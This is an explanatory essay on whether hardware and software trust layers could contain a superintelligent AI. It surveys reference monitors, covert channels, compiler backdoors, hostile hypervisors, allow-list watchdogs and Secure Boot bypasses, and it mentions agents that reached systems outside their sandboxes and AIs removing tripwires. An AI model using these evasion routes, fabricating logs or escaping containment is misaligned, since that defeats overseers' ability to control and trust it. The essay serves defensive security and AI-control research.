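# Can software checks contain a superintelligent AI that controls much of its own computing environment?

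## The question and the computer security behind it

Containment, in AI safety, means keeping an AI from affecting anything except through the channels its operators have allowed. The hardest case is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including computer security. One family of proposals relies on a trust layer, a small set of programs that controls what the AI's computers may run and what the AI may do, and checks that nobody has altered its own code or other programs. The question is whether such a layer could contain an AI that is much better at computer security than the layer's designers and has control of much of the surrounding hardware and software.

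Most of the concepts predate the worry about AI and come from the early 1970s, when people who did not trust one another began sharing computers.

### A server with an AI on it

An AI might run on a server in a data centre, much as a company rents space on a cloud provider's machine. Its program runs on an operating system, which allocates memory and gives programs access to files and devices. The operating system runs on a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine into isolated virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The AI has one virtual machine and other customers have the rest. The firmware, the code in the machine's chips that starts everything else, is beneath the hypervisor, and the hardware is beneath the firmware.

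Suppose the operators want the AI to analyse documents. It may read one folder of inputs and write to one folder of answers, which staff then read. It may not open network connections, start unapproved programs or access the other virtual machines.

The trust layer on this server has parts in the firmware and in the hypervisor. It checks files using hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. The trust layer can therefore store the hashes of approved files and compare them with the hashes of the files on the disk. This is an integrity check, a test of whether code or data is identical to an approved version. An intruder who can edit the stored hashes can approve anything, so the operators add a digital signature, a value that only the holder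 of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the public key can check. They sign the hashes on a separate machine, keep the secret key there, and leave only the public key on the server.

When the server starts, a first piece of code in read-only memory checks the firmware, the firmware checks the hypervisor, and the hypervisor checks the operating system. Nothing earlier checks the first piece, which engineers call the root of trust. If it is bad, none of the later checks can be relied on.

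A server can also prove to a second machine what software it has loaded, through a procedure called attestation. In a common form, the second machine sends a fresh random number, and a chip on the server returns that number with hashes of the loaded software, all signed with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the server from reusing a report made before it was compromised. A correct reply establishes which files the server loaded, but not that those files are free of mistakes or that nothing has changed in memory since.

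The trusted computing base is everything, including hardware, that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. Here it includes the root of trust, the firmware, the hypervisor, the processor, the signing chip and the trust layer. The AI's own operating system can stay outside the trusted computing base only as long as the AI cannot change the layers beneath that operating system.

### Anderson's reference monitor

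In 1972 the US Air Force wanted a single computer to serve users with high security clearances and users with none. Until then, security had mostly meant a barrier around the machine and everyone who used it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the report of an expert panel whose main concern was a "malicious user" already inside the barrier, with legitimate access and the ability to write programs. An AI that runs its own code on someone else's computer is in the same position, but a superintelligence would be a far better programmer than any human attacker the Air Force had in mind.

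The panel proposed a reference monitor, a checker that compares every request with a table of authorised uses. Each row of the table stands for a user or program, and each column for something it might want to use, such as a file or a device. On the example server, the AI's row would have "read" under the input folder, "write" under the answers folder and nothing at all under the network card. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

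- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the checker, its approvals mean nothing.
- Every access must pass through it. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism, and they too must be tamper-proof and small.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, which violated the second requirement. Even if GCOS III itself is treated as the checker, it was far too large to meet the third requirement, with between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions including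 its supporting software. It also failed the first, since testers had already broken into the system several times.

Smallness is the least obvious of the three requirements. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) equated it with being capable of proof. Engineers now call this kind of proof formal verification, which means a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a written statement of exactly what the system must and must not do. Proof quickly gets harder as programs grow. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has about a million possible paths, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Nobody can examine every path through an operating system of 100,000 instructions, and a single bad path may be enough for an attacker.

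Hiring people to attack the system is no substitute. When such a team gets in, the owner learns of one flaw. When it fails, Anderson argued, the owner learns only that the state of the system's security is unknown. (He added that no known team had failed so far.)

Trust in a system depends on how much of its code runs with full privileges, whatever that code is for. In the systems of 1972, the whole operating system could reach all of memory, so a mistake in any part of it could become a security hole. Anderson hoped to limit most of the operating system to the rights of the user it was currently serving, which would leave only a small core to prove correct. The panel also considered giving each user a separate virtual machine on top of a small control program, as IBM's CP-67 did. Such control programs were the ancestors of the hypervisor on the example server.

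A short checker can still have a large trusted computing base, since even five thousand lines of verified code depend on a processor with billions of transistors. Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor concept assumes working hardware, guards who protect the building, reliable identification of users, and secure communications. He also wanted proof that the tools used to build the software had no back doors. It was reasonable to make these assumptions when the adversary was a disloyal programmer at a terminal, but much of the disagreement about containing a superintelligence is about them.

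### Lampson's confinement problem

A reference monitor controls what a program may access. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked what a program can leak using only the access it is allowed. In his setting, a customer gives confidential data to a service program that belongs to someone else, and the question is whether the customer can be sure that the program will not pass the data to its owner.

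Some of the leaks Lampson listed are crude, such as writing the data to a file that the service's owner can read later. Others send no explicit message. If the owner gets a copy of the bill, the service can encode a few bits in the amount. If the system refuses to open a file that another program is using, "in use" and "free" can stand for one and zero, and three such files are enough to send a steady stream of bits. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the machine while the owner's program measures how fast the system responds. This last channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but coding theory provides ways to send messages reliably through noise. Lampson noted that they work however small the effect on performance is, as long as it isn't zero.

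He sorted the leaks into storage (such as files), legitimate channels (the bill) and covert channels. A covert channel is a route not meant for communication that a program deliberately uses to send information. A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or shared hardware rather than through an intended output. On the example server, the AI might signal to a program in another virtual machine by changing the load, or learn that program's secrets from the timing of shared hardware.

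Lampson first considered total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He rejected this as impractical because even a routine request to the operating system can leak information. His second rule allowed calls if every called program was either confined too or trusted. The operating system's core cannot be confined, so it has to be trusted. His next rule, which he called masking, required that the customer determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. The system must enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk traffic. Where enforcement would take too many resources, the fallback is to limit how many bits can leak.

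The aim was to confine an arbitrary program, which could be one written by a superintelligence or a superintelligence itself. If every channel is closed, the program's intelligence makes no difference, because it helps only with channels the designers missed. But Lampson thought a rigorous way of finding every channel was unlikely in any system of even moderate complexity, and he offered his six examples as the full range he had been able to think of. That might be enough for an ordinary untrustworthy program, but it is much less reassuring when the program can think of more channels than the designers did.

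Masking also has a problem that Lampson had little reason to consider. A customer can work out in advance what the bill should be, but the operators of the example server cannot do the same for the AI's answers, or they would not need the AI. The answers folder therefore remains a channel whose contents the AI chooses. The philosopher David Chalmers concluded more generally that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats his remark in arguing that powerful AI cannot be contained. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that such a system would be pointless because a machine sealed off from all information about the real world can't help with any real problem. A useful container therefore needs openings, and the dispute is over how narrow and how well guarded they can be.

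### How the idea reached AI

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) took up Chalmers's problem and recast Lampson's as the "AI confinement problem". He proposed a protocol for talking to a confined AI, with levels of communication graded by how much information passes, and a notion of safe questions. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm while people benefited from the AI. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers a little more time. The essay also gives an example of a covert channel, in which an AI controls the processor's cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code.

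The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the same idea as "boxing" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum contributors define boxing as building the AI's environment to minimise its interaction with the outside world. They call it a method of capability control, which limits what an AI can do, as opposed to motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. According to a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom's physical version removes devices such as robot arms and may add a metal enclosure to block radio signals. A popular variant is the oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates oracles as strictly safer than general AIs but still not particularly safe, because an oracle can manipulate the people who read its answers.

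More recent work adapts Lampson's framework to AI. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists his rules as minimum requirements for confining AI, and adds that leaks into the confined system are also dangerous, because information about the outside world can help the AI find weaknesses. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) replaces his fixed programs with learned agents that act strategically.

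The closest thing to an engineer's list of requirements is by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, who had published a less detailed version in 2016. They divide the work into seven problems:

- modelling the threat, meaning what the AI might want and be able to do;
- trading security against usability, with light, medium and heavy grades of containment;
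- choosing concrete mechanisms;
- managing sensitive information, including facts the AI should not learn;
- human factors, such as messages from the AI that reach untrained staff;
- tripwires, which detect dangerous behaviour and shut the AI down;
- graceful degradation, so that the failure of one part does not open the whole container.

For the last of these, they recommend several dissimilar barriers together with intrusion detection. They also want a design that independent reviewers will eventually trust, even if it needs a few simple fixes first. It should be convenient to use, because a researcher who finds the container a nuisance may disable something critical to get work done. They consider unplugging the network insufficient because it does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from the AI inside.

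Babcock and colleagues wanted containers for testing AI systems while other researchers worked on making the systems themselves safe. They did not claim that such containers would hold a superintelligence indefinitely. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had shown critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think that any of them could withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence.

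### Why put the safeguard outside the AI?

Developers could instead build the safeguard into the AI's own program, as a rule it must follow or a tripwire in its code. Babcock and colleagues explain why this looks fragile. According to a well-known hypothesis, an AI with almost any goal will also pursue self-preservation and more resources, because these help with most goals. Such an AI has a reason to remove a tripwire that might shut it down, and can do so if it has full control over its hardware. A boundary outside the AI could keep it from disabling the tripwires or even finding out which ones exist. A watchdog that enforces an allow-list, which permits only approved programs, applies the same idea.

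A second, considerable advantage of confinement is that it doesn't require understanding how the AI thinks, which is hard to learn from the inside of a large neural network. As Lampson observed, confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, rather than a property of the program. An AI can therefore be refused a network connection even if nobody understands its reasoning.

But moving the safeguard into the environment helps only if the AI does not also control the environment. If the AI on the example server writes the next version of the hypervisor, a check in the hypervisor is no longer meaningfully independent of the AI.

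### The case for a trust layer

Put as carefully as possible, the argument that a trust layer could contain a superintelligence has five premises.

1. The checker stays out of the AI's reach. The AI cannot change the trust layer, the stored hashes or anything beneath them, whatever it does to the software above.
2. Its barriers do not yield to intelligence. Getting past them takes something that thinking harder does not supply, such as a secret key the AI has never had.
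3. It has no exploitable flaw. Neither the design, nor the code, nor the hardware beneath contains a mistake that the AI could use.
4. Passing its checks is enough for safety. Nothing that the specification permits, including anything the AI might write in the answers folder, does serious harm.
5. The people who build and run it are not turned. The AI does not trick, persuade, bribe or threaten anyone who holds a key or can approve a change, a danger that Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-played "AI box" experiments made familiar.

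If all five hold, the AI is contained.

A critic of the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Doing so would remove this argument's support for thinking the AI would stay contained, but it wouldn't show that the AI would escape. The premises also depend on one another. For example, a flaw in the hypervisor or an engineer who signs a bad update can put the checker within the AI's reach. Someone who treated the five premises as independent and was 90% sure of each would be only 59% sure that all five were true.

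## How much of the computer the AI controls

The case for a trust layer assumes that the checker stays out of the AI's reach. Whether this is true depends on what else the AI controls. An AI that controls "much of its own environment" might have a user account on one server, or it might have written that server's operating system. A checker that is safe in the first case may be worthless in the second. We can be more precise by separating degrees of control, based on how much of the computing environment the AI can read, change or write itself, and six degrees are enough for most of the argument.

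| Degree | What the AI can do | Checker that can still be out of reach | Reports the AI could fabricate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange text, nothing else | Any software on the server | Its own answers, including its account of its reasoning |
| 2 | Run programs as an ordinary user | The operating system | Output and logs of its own programs |
| 3 | Administer its operating system | The hypervisor | Anything that software inside its virtual machine displays |
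| 4 | Control the hypervisor or firmware | A separate chip, a second machine, a person at the server | The whole machine as its software sees it, including the clock |
| 5 | Control many networked machines | Equipment off the network | Agreement between machines, backups, staff messages |
| 6 | Write or review the trust layer, the compilers or the chip designs | Tools and hardware made without the AI | Code reviews, test results, and source code that doesn't match what runs |

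The third column lists checkers that the AI's permissions don't cover. A mistake in one of them could still let the AI in.

An AI can reach a high degree without passing through all the lower ones. For example, an AI that only exchanges text with a programmer can write part of a hypervisor if the programmer copies its code into the product. This AI has only degree 1 permissions, but writing hypervisor code puts it at degree 6, which is the degree that matters for safety.

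### From text to administrator rights

At degree 1, the AI on the example server receives documents and returns answers. The answers may be false, and so may any explanation of how the AI reached them, but the AI cannot alter the server's records.

Suppose the staff now let the AI run programs, and ask it to write some software, test it and report the results. The AI can write "all tests passed" in a log without running any tests. But the operating system keeps its own record of which programs ran, and an ordinary user can't edit that record, so the staff can check the log against it.

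An administrator can edit the record and replace the tool that displays it. At degree 3, even a hash computed inside the virtual machine proves little, because the tool may print the expected value without reading the file. The check has to move down to the hypervisor. According to *Stealthy Malware Detection and Monitoring* (2010), a checker outside the virtual machine is much harder to tamper with, but it faces a "semantic gap" between the information available outside and the information available to software inside. The hypervisor has access to disk blocks, memory and network packets, but files and running programs exist only in the operating system's interpretation of that data. A monitor can reconstruct the files and programs by reading the operating system's internal tables, but an AI that administers the operating system can change those tables.

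A hypervisor is therefore better at enforcing crude rules, such as denying the virtual machine a network card, than at working out what the AI is doing.

### A false picture of the machine

At degree 4 the AI is underneath the software that is supposed to monitor it. In *SubVirt*, King, Chen and colleagues (2006) studied this position from the attacker's side by building malicious software that places its own hypervisor beneath an existing operating system, which then keeps running inside a virtual machine.

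Lower layers of a computer provide everything that upper layers treat as the machine. When a program reads a file, it sends a request to the operating system, which passes it to what appears to be the disk. A hostile hypervisor can intercept that request and return a clean copy of the file while a different version runs. An integrity check then correctly hashes the clean copy and finds nothing wrong. Better hash functions and longer keys don't help, because the check never receives the version that is running.

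A hypervisor that gives software a false picture of the computer leaves traces. It uses processor time, memory and disk space, and imitating every device attached to the computer is very difficult. But the hypervisor can hide some of these traces, for example by slowing down the clock that software reads. King and colleagues therefore suggested timing the machine with a clock the hypervisor can't influence, such as the user's wristwatch. They described detection by software running above the hypervisor as an arms race in which the lower layer has the fundamental advantage. One of them accidentally used an infected machine and didn't notice.

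They preferred to check for the hostile layer from beneath it or from outside it. Someone can start the computer from a clean CD-ROM and read the disk while the hostile layer isn't running. Since such a layer can imitate a shutdown and restart, they recommended unplugging the machine first. In a data centre, a person has to walk to the server to do this.

If the AI also controls the firmware, starting from a clean disk is not enough, because the firmware runs first and determines what loads. The operators then need hardware that the AI's code does not control. Measured boot uses a separate chip to record what the machine loads, while software-only attestation tries to check the machine's software by timing its responses, without special hardware.

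At degree 5 the AI may also control the second machine. Operators often protect a log by keeping copies elsewhere and checking that they agree. If three machines hold copies and the operators trust the majority, one corrupted machine does no harm, but an AI that controls two of them decides what the record shows. It could also alter the backups and the messages in which staff ask each other whether something looks wrong. Attestation is more reliable here because controlling more machines doesn't help the AI forge a signature from a chip whose key is still secret, though the AI could still block or delay the report. Otherwise the operators must rely on things off the network, such as an offline computer, a printed list of approved hashes, or an electricity meter that somebody reads in person.

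### Thompson's compiler

All of this assumes that the checker, which the AI has helped make at degree 6, is sound. The obvious precaution is for people to read the checker's source code before they use it, but this has a well-known flaw.

People write and read source code, but the computer runs an executable, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in three stages how an executable can do things its source code does not specify in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

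He began with a self-reproducing program, which prints an exact copy of its own source code. Students write such programs as an exercise, but they have two properties he needed later. Another program can easily write one, and a self-reproducing program can carry any amount of extra code and reproduce that too.

The second stage was about a compiler that "learns". Programmers wrote the C compiler in C, so each version of the compiler translates the source code of the next. In C, the characters `\n` stand for a new line. The compiler's source handles them with an instruction that amounts to "if you see `\n`, produce `\n`", and the existing executable supplies the numerical code for a new line. To add `\v` for a vertical tab, a programmer first has to write the number 11 in the source, because the old compiler would reject `\v`. After compiling the source and installing the result, the programmer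 can replace the 11 with `\v`. The source code then no longer contains the number, but each new compiler gets it from the executable that compiled it.

In the third stage Thompson used the same trick for an attack. He added code to the compiler that recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled it to accept a password of his own as well as the user's. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this code, so he added a second piece that recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both pieces, using the self-reproducing program from the first stage. He compiled this once, installed the executable, and deleted both pieces from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source produced a corrupt compiler, which produced a corrupt login program.

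He concluded that no amount of checking source code can make untrusted code safe. His example was the compiler, but he said an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode (its lowest-level instructions) would have served as well. He credited the idea to an Air Force study of an early version of the Multics operating system. Karger and Schell wrote the study in 1974, two years after Anderson's panel reported to the Air Force.

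Wheeler (2010) states in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs and that nobody ever detected it. The claim that nobody detected it is doubtful. In *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes that relies on online comments, thaliaarchi writes that a programmer noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. If so, a bug in Thompson's addition revealed the attack, and it would be unwise to count on a superintelligence making a similar mistake.

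A trust layer built with such a compiler would pass every check in the previous section. The operators would review clean source code, compile it, compute the hash of the corrupt executable and sign it. The integrity check would then correctly confirm that the server was running the approved file. A proof about the source code would still be true, but it would not describe the program in memory.

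### Remedies, and what they assume

Recompiling everything from source doesn't help if the compiler is already corrupt, because the corrupt compiler reinserts the attack. People also can't compare a modern compiler's executable with its source by hand, because both are far too large and change too often.

**Reproducible builds** are a partial remedy. Several parties independently compile the same source with the same tools and check that the resulting files are identical. If one party's build machine inserts something, its file will differ. This check doesn't catch Thompson's attack, because everyone uses the same corrupt compiler and gets the same corrupt result. Reproducing a build exactly is also hard. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, found that many organisations don't record enough detail to rebuild their own software exactly. He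 had difficulty recreating the compiler in the Fedora version of Linux even with help from Red Hat, the company behind it.

**Diverse double-compiling** deals with Thompson's attack directly. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out. Let A be the compiler under suspicion, s its source code, and T a second compiler of different origin. Write c(s, T) for the executable that T produces from s. The test is whether

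c(s, c(s, T)) = A

down to the last bit. The inner step uses T to compile A's source. The result won't look like A, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source says A behaves. Two compilers that behave identically produce the same output from the same input. So when the new compiler translates s again, in the outer step, it should produce exactly what a clean A would produce when compiling itself. If A contains a hidden addition and T does not, the files differ. (This is the simple case, in which A was its own parent. If another version built A, the inner step uses that version's source.)

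Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler used in industry. The most informative test used a small Lisp compiler in which a Thompson-style attack had been deliberately planted. This compiler translated an ordinary factorial function exactly as the clean version did, but altered a login program. Double-compiling reproduced the clean compiler and showed where the corrupt one differed.

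The test assumes that the compiler T, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files contain nothing that affects the result. This assumption matters more than usual when the attacker is a superintelligence. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways. To pass the test, an attacker has to put the same addition into every compiler the defenders might choose as T. Wheeler pointed out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where defenders must protect everything and an attacker needs only one way in. The defenders can even write their own compiler and keep it secret.

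This advantage shrinks if the AI has influenced all the current compilers or controls the machines that store them. But a compiler archived before the AI existed cannot contain the AI's additions, provided the AI has never had access to the archive. Wheeler proposed trying the method with a much older operating system and a different type of processor, and an old computer kept in storage may be one of the better defences available at degree 6.

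A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. Somebody still has to check the source for flaws, and Wheeler acknowledged that an attacker can write harmful code that looks innocent. Programmers hold contests in writing such code. He thought that simple measures, such as reformatting the code before reading it and using languages that rule out common errors, would defeat many of the published examples. That is reassuring about human tricks, but an AI that wrote the source could put a subtle flaw in plain view and would not need Thompson's attack. Reviewing the source therefore seems to me the weaker point in the defence.

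**Building from a tiny hand-checked program** avoids relying on any existing compiler. Programmers start with an executable of perhaps a few hundred bytes, which a person can check byte by byte. It might only turn typed digits into machine instructions. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool, then a simple compiler, and eventually a full one, with readable source code at every step. Wheeler mentions a similar demonstration, in which a small C compiler started from relatively little other software and compiled the Linux kernel each time the machine booted. The method still assumes that people have reviewed every source file, and that their computer displays the true bytes and executes them faithfully. At degree 4 or above, the AI may be able to falsify both the display and the execution.

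All the remedies ultimately depend on a processor. Wheeler argued that double-compiling could in theory extend to chips, but the comparison is much harder. Two good chips made from the same design have small physical differences, so even an electron microscope may show harmless mismatches. Manufacturers also adjust designs, and contracts may forbid the designers to see those changes. Checking one chip also doesn't verify the next, whereas anyone can confirm that two files are identical. If the AI helped design the processor, older hardware is again the most credible check.

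### Where present systems stand

AI companies already use AI to write much of their software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to Google figures in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share of the company's new code was 25% in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, and human developers review the code.

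The companies report these numbers themselves and may count differently. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and admits gaps in its attribution. The rest of the industry seems to have been well behind. Fortune (2026) cites a figure of about 30% for Microsoft in April 2025 and a study in *Science* that put the share at about 29% for Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub.

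None of the figures measures how much of the AI's work goes into compilers, hypervisors or security checks, the subject of degree 6. But the general direction is clear, and AI now reviews code as well. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. The company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it is useful against honest mistakes. It is a much weaker safeguard against deliberate flaws, because a model checking code written by the same kind of model is like a compiler checking itself. By contrast, Wheeler's method relies on a second compiler with a different origin.

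Anthropic says that human review has also become a bottleneck, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spends the same hours on review as before has an eighth as much time for each line.

Judged by their permissions, coding agents are mostly at degree 2 or 3, since they run programs and often administer the machine they work on. Some have more control. Anthropic describes an engineer giving Claude access to a computing cluster to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, which is at least a step towards degree 5. An agent's actual degree can also differ from the one its developers intended. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had reached systems outside their assigned environments.

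Developers who want a trust layer to work later have to decide now which code the AI is not allowed to write, even though these systems are not superintelligences and the coding figures are no evidence that any of them has planted anything. The trust layer is small enough for people to write by hand. Thompson's argument means the same rule has to cover the compiler and the firmware, which is a bigger job, but the compiler can be simple because it doesn't need to be fast to build a small trust layer. Wheeler noted that a compiler with few features and little optimisation is much easier to verify.

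## Allowing only approved programs to run

Suppose people have written a small trust layer themselves and built it with a compiler they have good reason to trust. The trust layer then has to decide which other programs may run. The simplest rule is an allow-list, where the trust layer compares each program's hash with a list of approved hashes and refuses to run the program if there is no match. This way, it doesn't have to recognise an attack or understand what a program is for.

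Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021, revised 2022) is the most explicit proposal for containing an artificial superintelligence (ASI) in this way. Yampolskiy is the researcher who called long-term confinement unlikely. The plan includes a worldwide kill switch for AIs, but its main technical component is a set of "watchdogs", small separate computers placed between a machine's main processor and its disk, network and memory.

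### One program's path through the watchdogs

Suppose the AI on the example server needs a converter that turns PDF documents into plain text. Under the proposal, the converter goes through these steps:

1. The vendor endorses the converter, and its hash goes into a repository on a separate server.
2. The "executable watchdog" keeps the converter on a drive that the main processor can't write to. Software on the main processor therefore can't alter the stored copy, and the watchdog installs updates itself.
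3. When the processor asks for the converter, the watchdog hashes the file and compares the result with its local copy of the repository's list.
4. If the hash is unknown, the watchdog interrupts the transfer, and the converter never reaches memory. The watchdog doesn't analyse the file or look for signs of malice.
5. If the hash is on the list, the converter runs. Without warning, the "processor watchdog" freezes the processor for a millisecond and checks whether the programs in memory still match.
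6. If something doesn't match, the watchdog reports it to an outside recorder by a route that the AI can't observe.

The executable watchdog treats scripts and configuration files the same way. Programs that the AI writes can run only inside a special virtual machine, and only after they are registered in a separate repository. Outside that virtual machine, the computer treats them as malware. The AI also can't read the software that humans use.

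Wittkotter and Yampolskiy require the AI's programs to be certified but describe validation as optional, so a program may be certified without anyone having studied it. A matching hash would then show only that the AI is running exactly what it submitted.

### Why the design needs its own hardware

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest treating the ability to alter any compiled program as a defining feature of a superintelligence. They also assume that the AI could be present in every device, including network cards and old USB sticks. This combines degrees 4 and 5 on the scale of control, on most of the world's computers. They are deliberately pessimistic because they want to test defences against the worst case rather than predict what an AI will do. But they don't give the AI supernatural powers. They expect it to have a lasting advantage in complex systems and hope that simple devices outside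 its reach can offset that advantage.

An AI that can alter any program can alter a check that runs on the main processor. The watchdogs are therefore separate hardware on the data bus, which connects the processor to components such as the drive. Software on the processor can reach the drive only through this bus.

An AI that can alter the encryption software can copy every key that software handles, so Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that any key the main processor has used is stolen. With the right stolen key, the AI could impersonate the repository and send the watchdog a list that includes the AI's own programs.

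They therefore put all keys in "key-safes", hardware stores that never reveal a key in readable form, and have separate units do the encrypting and decrypting. They prohibit any software version of these units. An imitation could be detected because it would lack certain keys that the real units receive during manufacture. The scheme hides even public keys, so it is incompatible with the openly published keys that secure internet connections rely on today.

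For a single server, key-safes are more than the operators need. A public key must be authentic, but it needn't be secret. If the operators sign the allow-list elsewhere, as they already do with the hashes, and put the public key in the watchdog's read-only memory, the server holds no secret for the AI to steal. The watchdog would also need a counter that only goes up, so that the AI couldn't pass off an old list with a valid signature as the current one. Key-safes make more sense for the paper's actual aim, which is to protect devices everywhere that constantly exchange updates with servers.

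Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also allow a software version of the processor watchdog, which could run inside the AI's virtual machine on existing computers. As their assumptions imply, they call it less secure because it shares a processor and memory with the programs it checks. They prefer one watchdog in the operating system and another in the virtual machine, each checking the other. If both are software, an AI that can alter any program could still alter both at once.

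Hardware watchdogs still depend on whoever designs and updates them, which is the same problem as in degree 6. The paper's proposed solution is open chip designs that many experts keep checking. The paper reports no prototype or measurements, and its first version, posted in November 2021, had not been peer reviewed. The proposal is better read as a clear statement of what an integrity-checking trust layer would need than as evidence that one would work.

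### Secure boot and measured boot

Ordinary computers already do part of this with Secure Boot, a widely used form of the startup checks on the example server. Secure Boot relies on certificates stored in the firmware, according to Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations*. A certificate links a public key to its owner, so approving a certificate approves everything its owner signs with the matching secret key.

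The firmware has a list of approved certificates and hashes, the DB, and a list of revoked ones, the DBX. When the computer starts, the firmware checks the signature of the boot manager, the program that loads the operating system, against the DB. It also checks that the DBX doesn't rule the boot manager out. If either check fails, the firmware doesn't run the boot manager. Otherwise, the boot manager runs and checks the core of the operating system, which then checks its drivers.

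Two more keys protect the lists. The key exchange key (KEK) signs changes to the DB and the DBX. The platform key, which usually belongs to the computer's manufacturer, signs changes to the KEK.

Measured boot, by contrast, doesn't block anything. The separate chip that keeps its record is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Before each stage runs the next one, it hashes that next stage and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM adds the hash to a register that software can't set to a value of its choice:

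new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage)

Here H is a hash function applied to the two values joined together. If the register starts at 0 and the computer loads a boot manager b and then an operating system core k, the final value is H(H(0, h(b)), h(k)), where h(b) and h(k) are their hashes. A malicious k is recorded before it runs. To erase that record, it would have to find an input that turns the current value into the clean one, which would mean breaking the hash function. The TPM can sign the final value for another machine, which is the attestation procedure described earlier. It can also withhold the disk's decryption key unless the value is correct.

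But the TPM accepts whatever hashes the computer sends, without reading the disk itself. An AI that controls the code making the first measurement can therefore send the hash of a clean boot manager and run a different one. The executable watchdog avoids this problem by reading the file itself. The processor watchdog also keeps checking after startup, when Secure Boot has finished. After that, a computer usually relies on an allow-list that its operating system enforces, and an AI at degree 3 can switch that off.

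AI companies use lists of approved programs mainly to stop people stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. In May 2025, Anthropic included allow-lists for software on its endpoints, such as staff computers, among more than 100 security controls for protecting weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI labs against the most capable states, is stricter. Machines with direct access to the weights would run only tested and signed code, and nobody could write code interactively on them.

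The draft also includes something close to a watchdog. The accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model, would check firmware signatures themselves and reject unsigned firmware, even from someone with full control of the host computer. Current products don't fully meet this standard. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the host's processor for memory isolation and code verification. The draft counts misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers didn't intend, as a kind of insider threat, but doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat.

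### How Secure Boot has failed

BlackLotus, which became public in 2023, is a bootkit, a malicious program that loads early enough to control how the operating system starts. It bypasses Secure Boot (Microsoft tracks the bypass as CVE-2023-24932) by bringing along an old Windows boot manager with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in newer versions, but the old version still had a valid signature and wasn't on the revoked list, so Secure Boot accepted it, as it was designed to do.

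The remedy is to revoke the old boot managers. But Microsoft had signed them with a 2011 certificate that it also used to sign many legitimate ones. Microsoft warns that once a computer's DBX includes that certificate, the computer can no longer start from older recovery disks, USB drives or network servers. Reformatting the disk doesn't undo the change. Microsoft therefore proceeded slowly. Its advisory, *CVE-2023-24932 Secure Boot Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, describes the protections as still off by default in July 2025. On Microsoft's community site in May 2026, an administrator who had only just learned of the plan understood it to mean that the revocation would come during 2026.

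The 2011 certificates also began to expire in June 2026. Expiry doesn't make the firmware reject everything signed with them, so it is no substitute for revocation. But Microsoft warned that computers without the 2023 replacement certificates could no longer receive security updates for their startup software. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* says that organisations that manage their own machines have to make sure both the DB and the KEK get the new certificates. On servers, administrators have to install the certificates by hand, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Explains What Happens if PCs Miss June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline*.

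In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported PKfail, a failure one level higher, in which hundreds of computer models had shipped with platform keys meant only for testing. The keys' certificates carried labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", and the secret half of one key had leaked. Anyone with that secret half and sufficient access to an affected computer could approve their own startup software.

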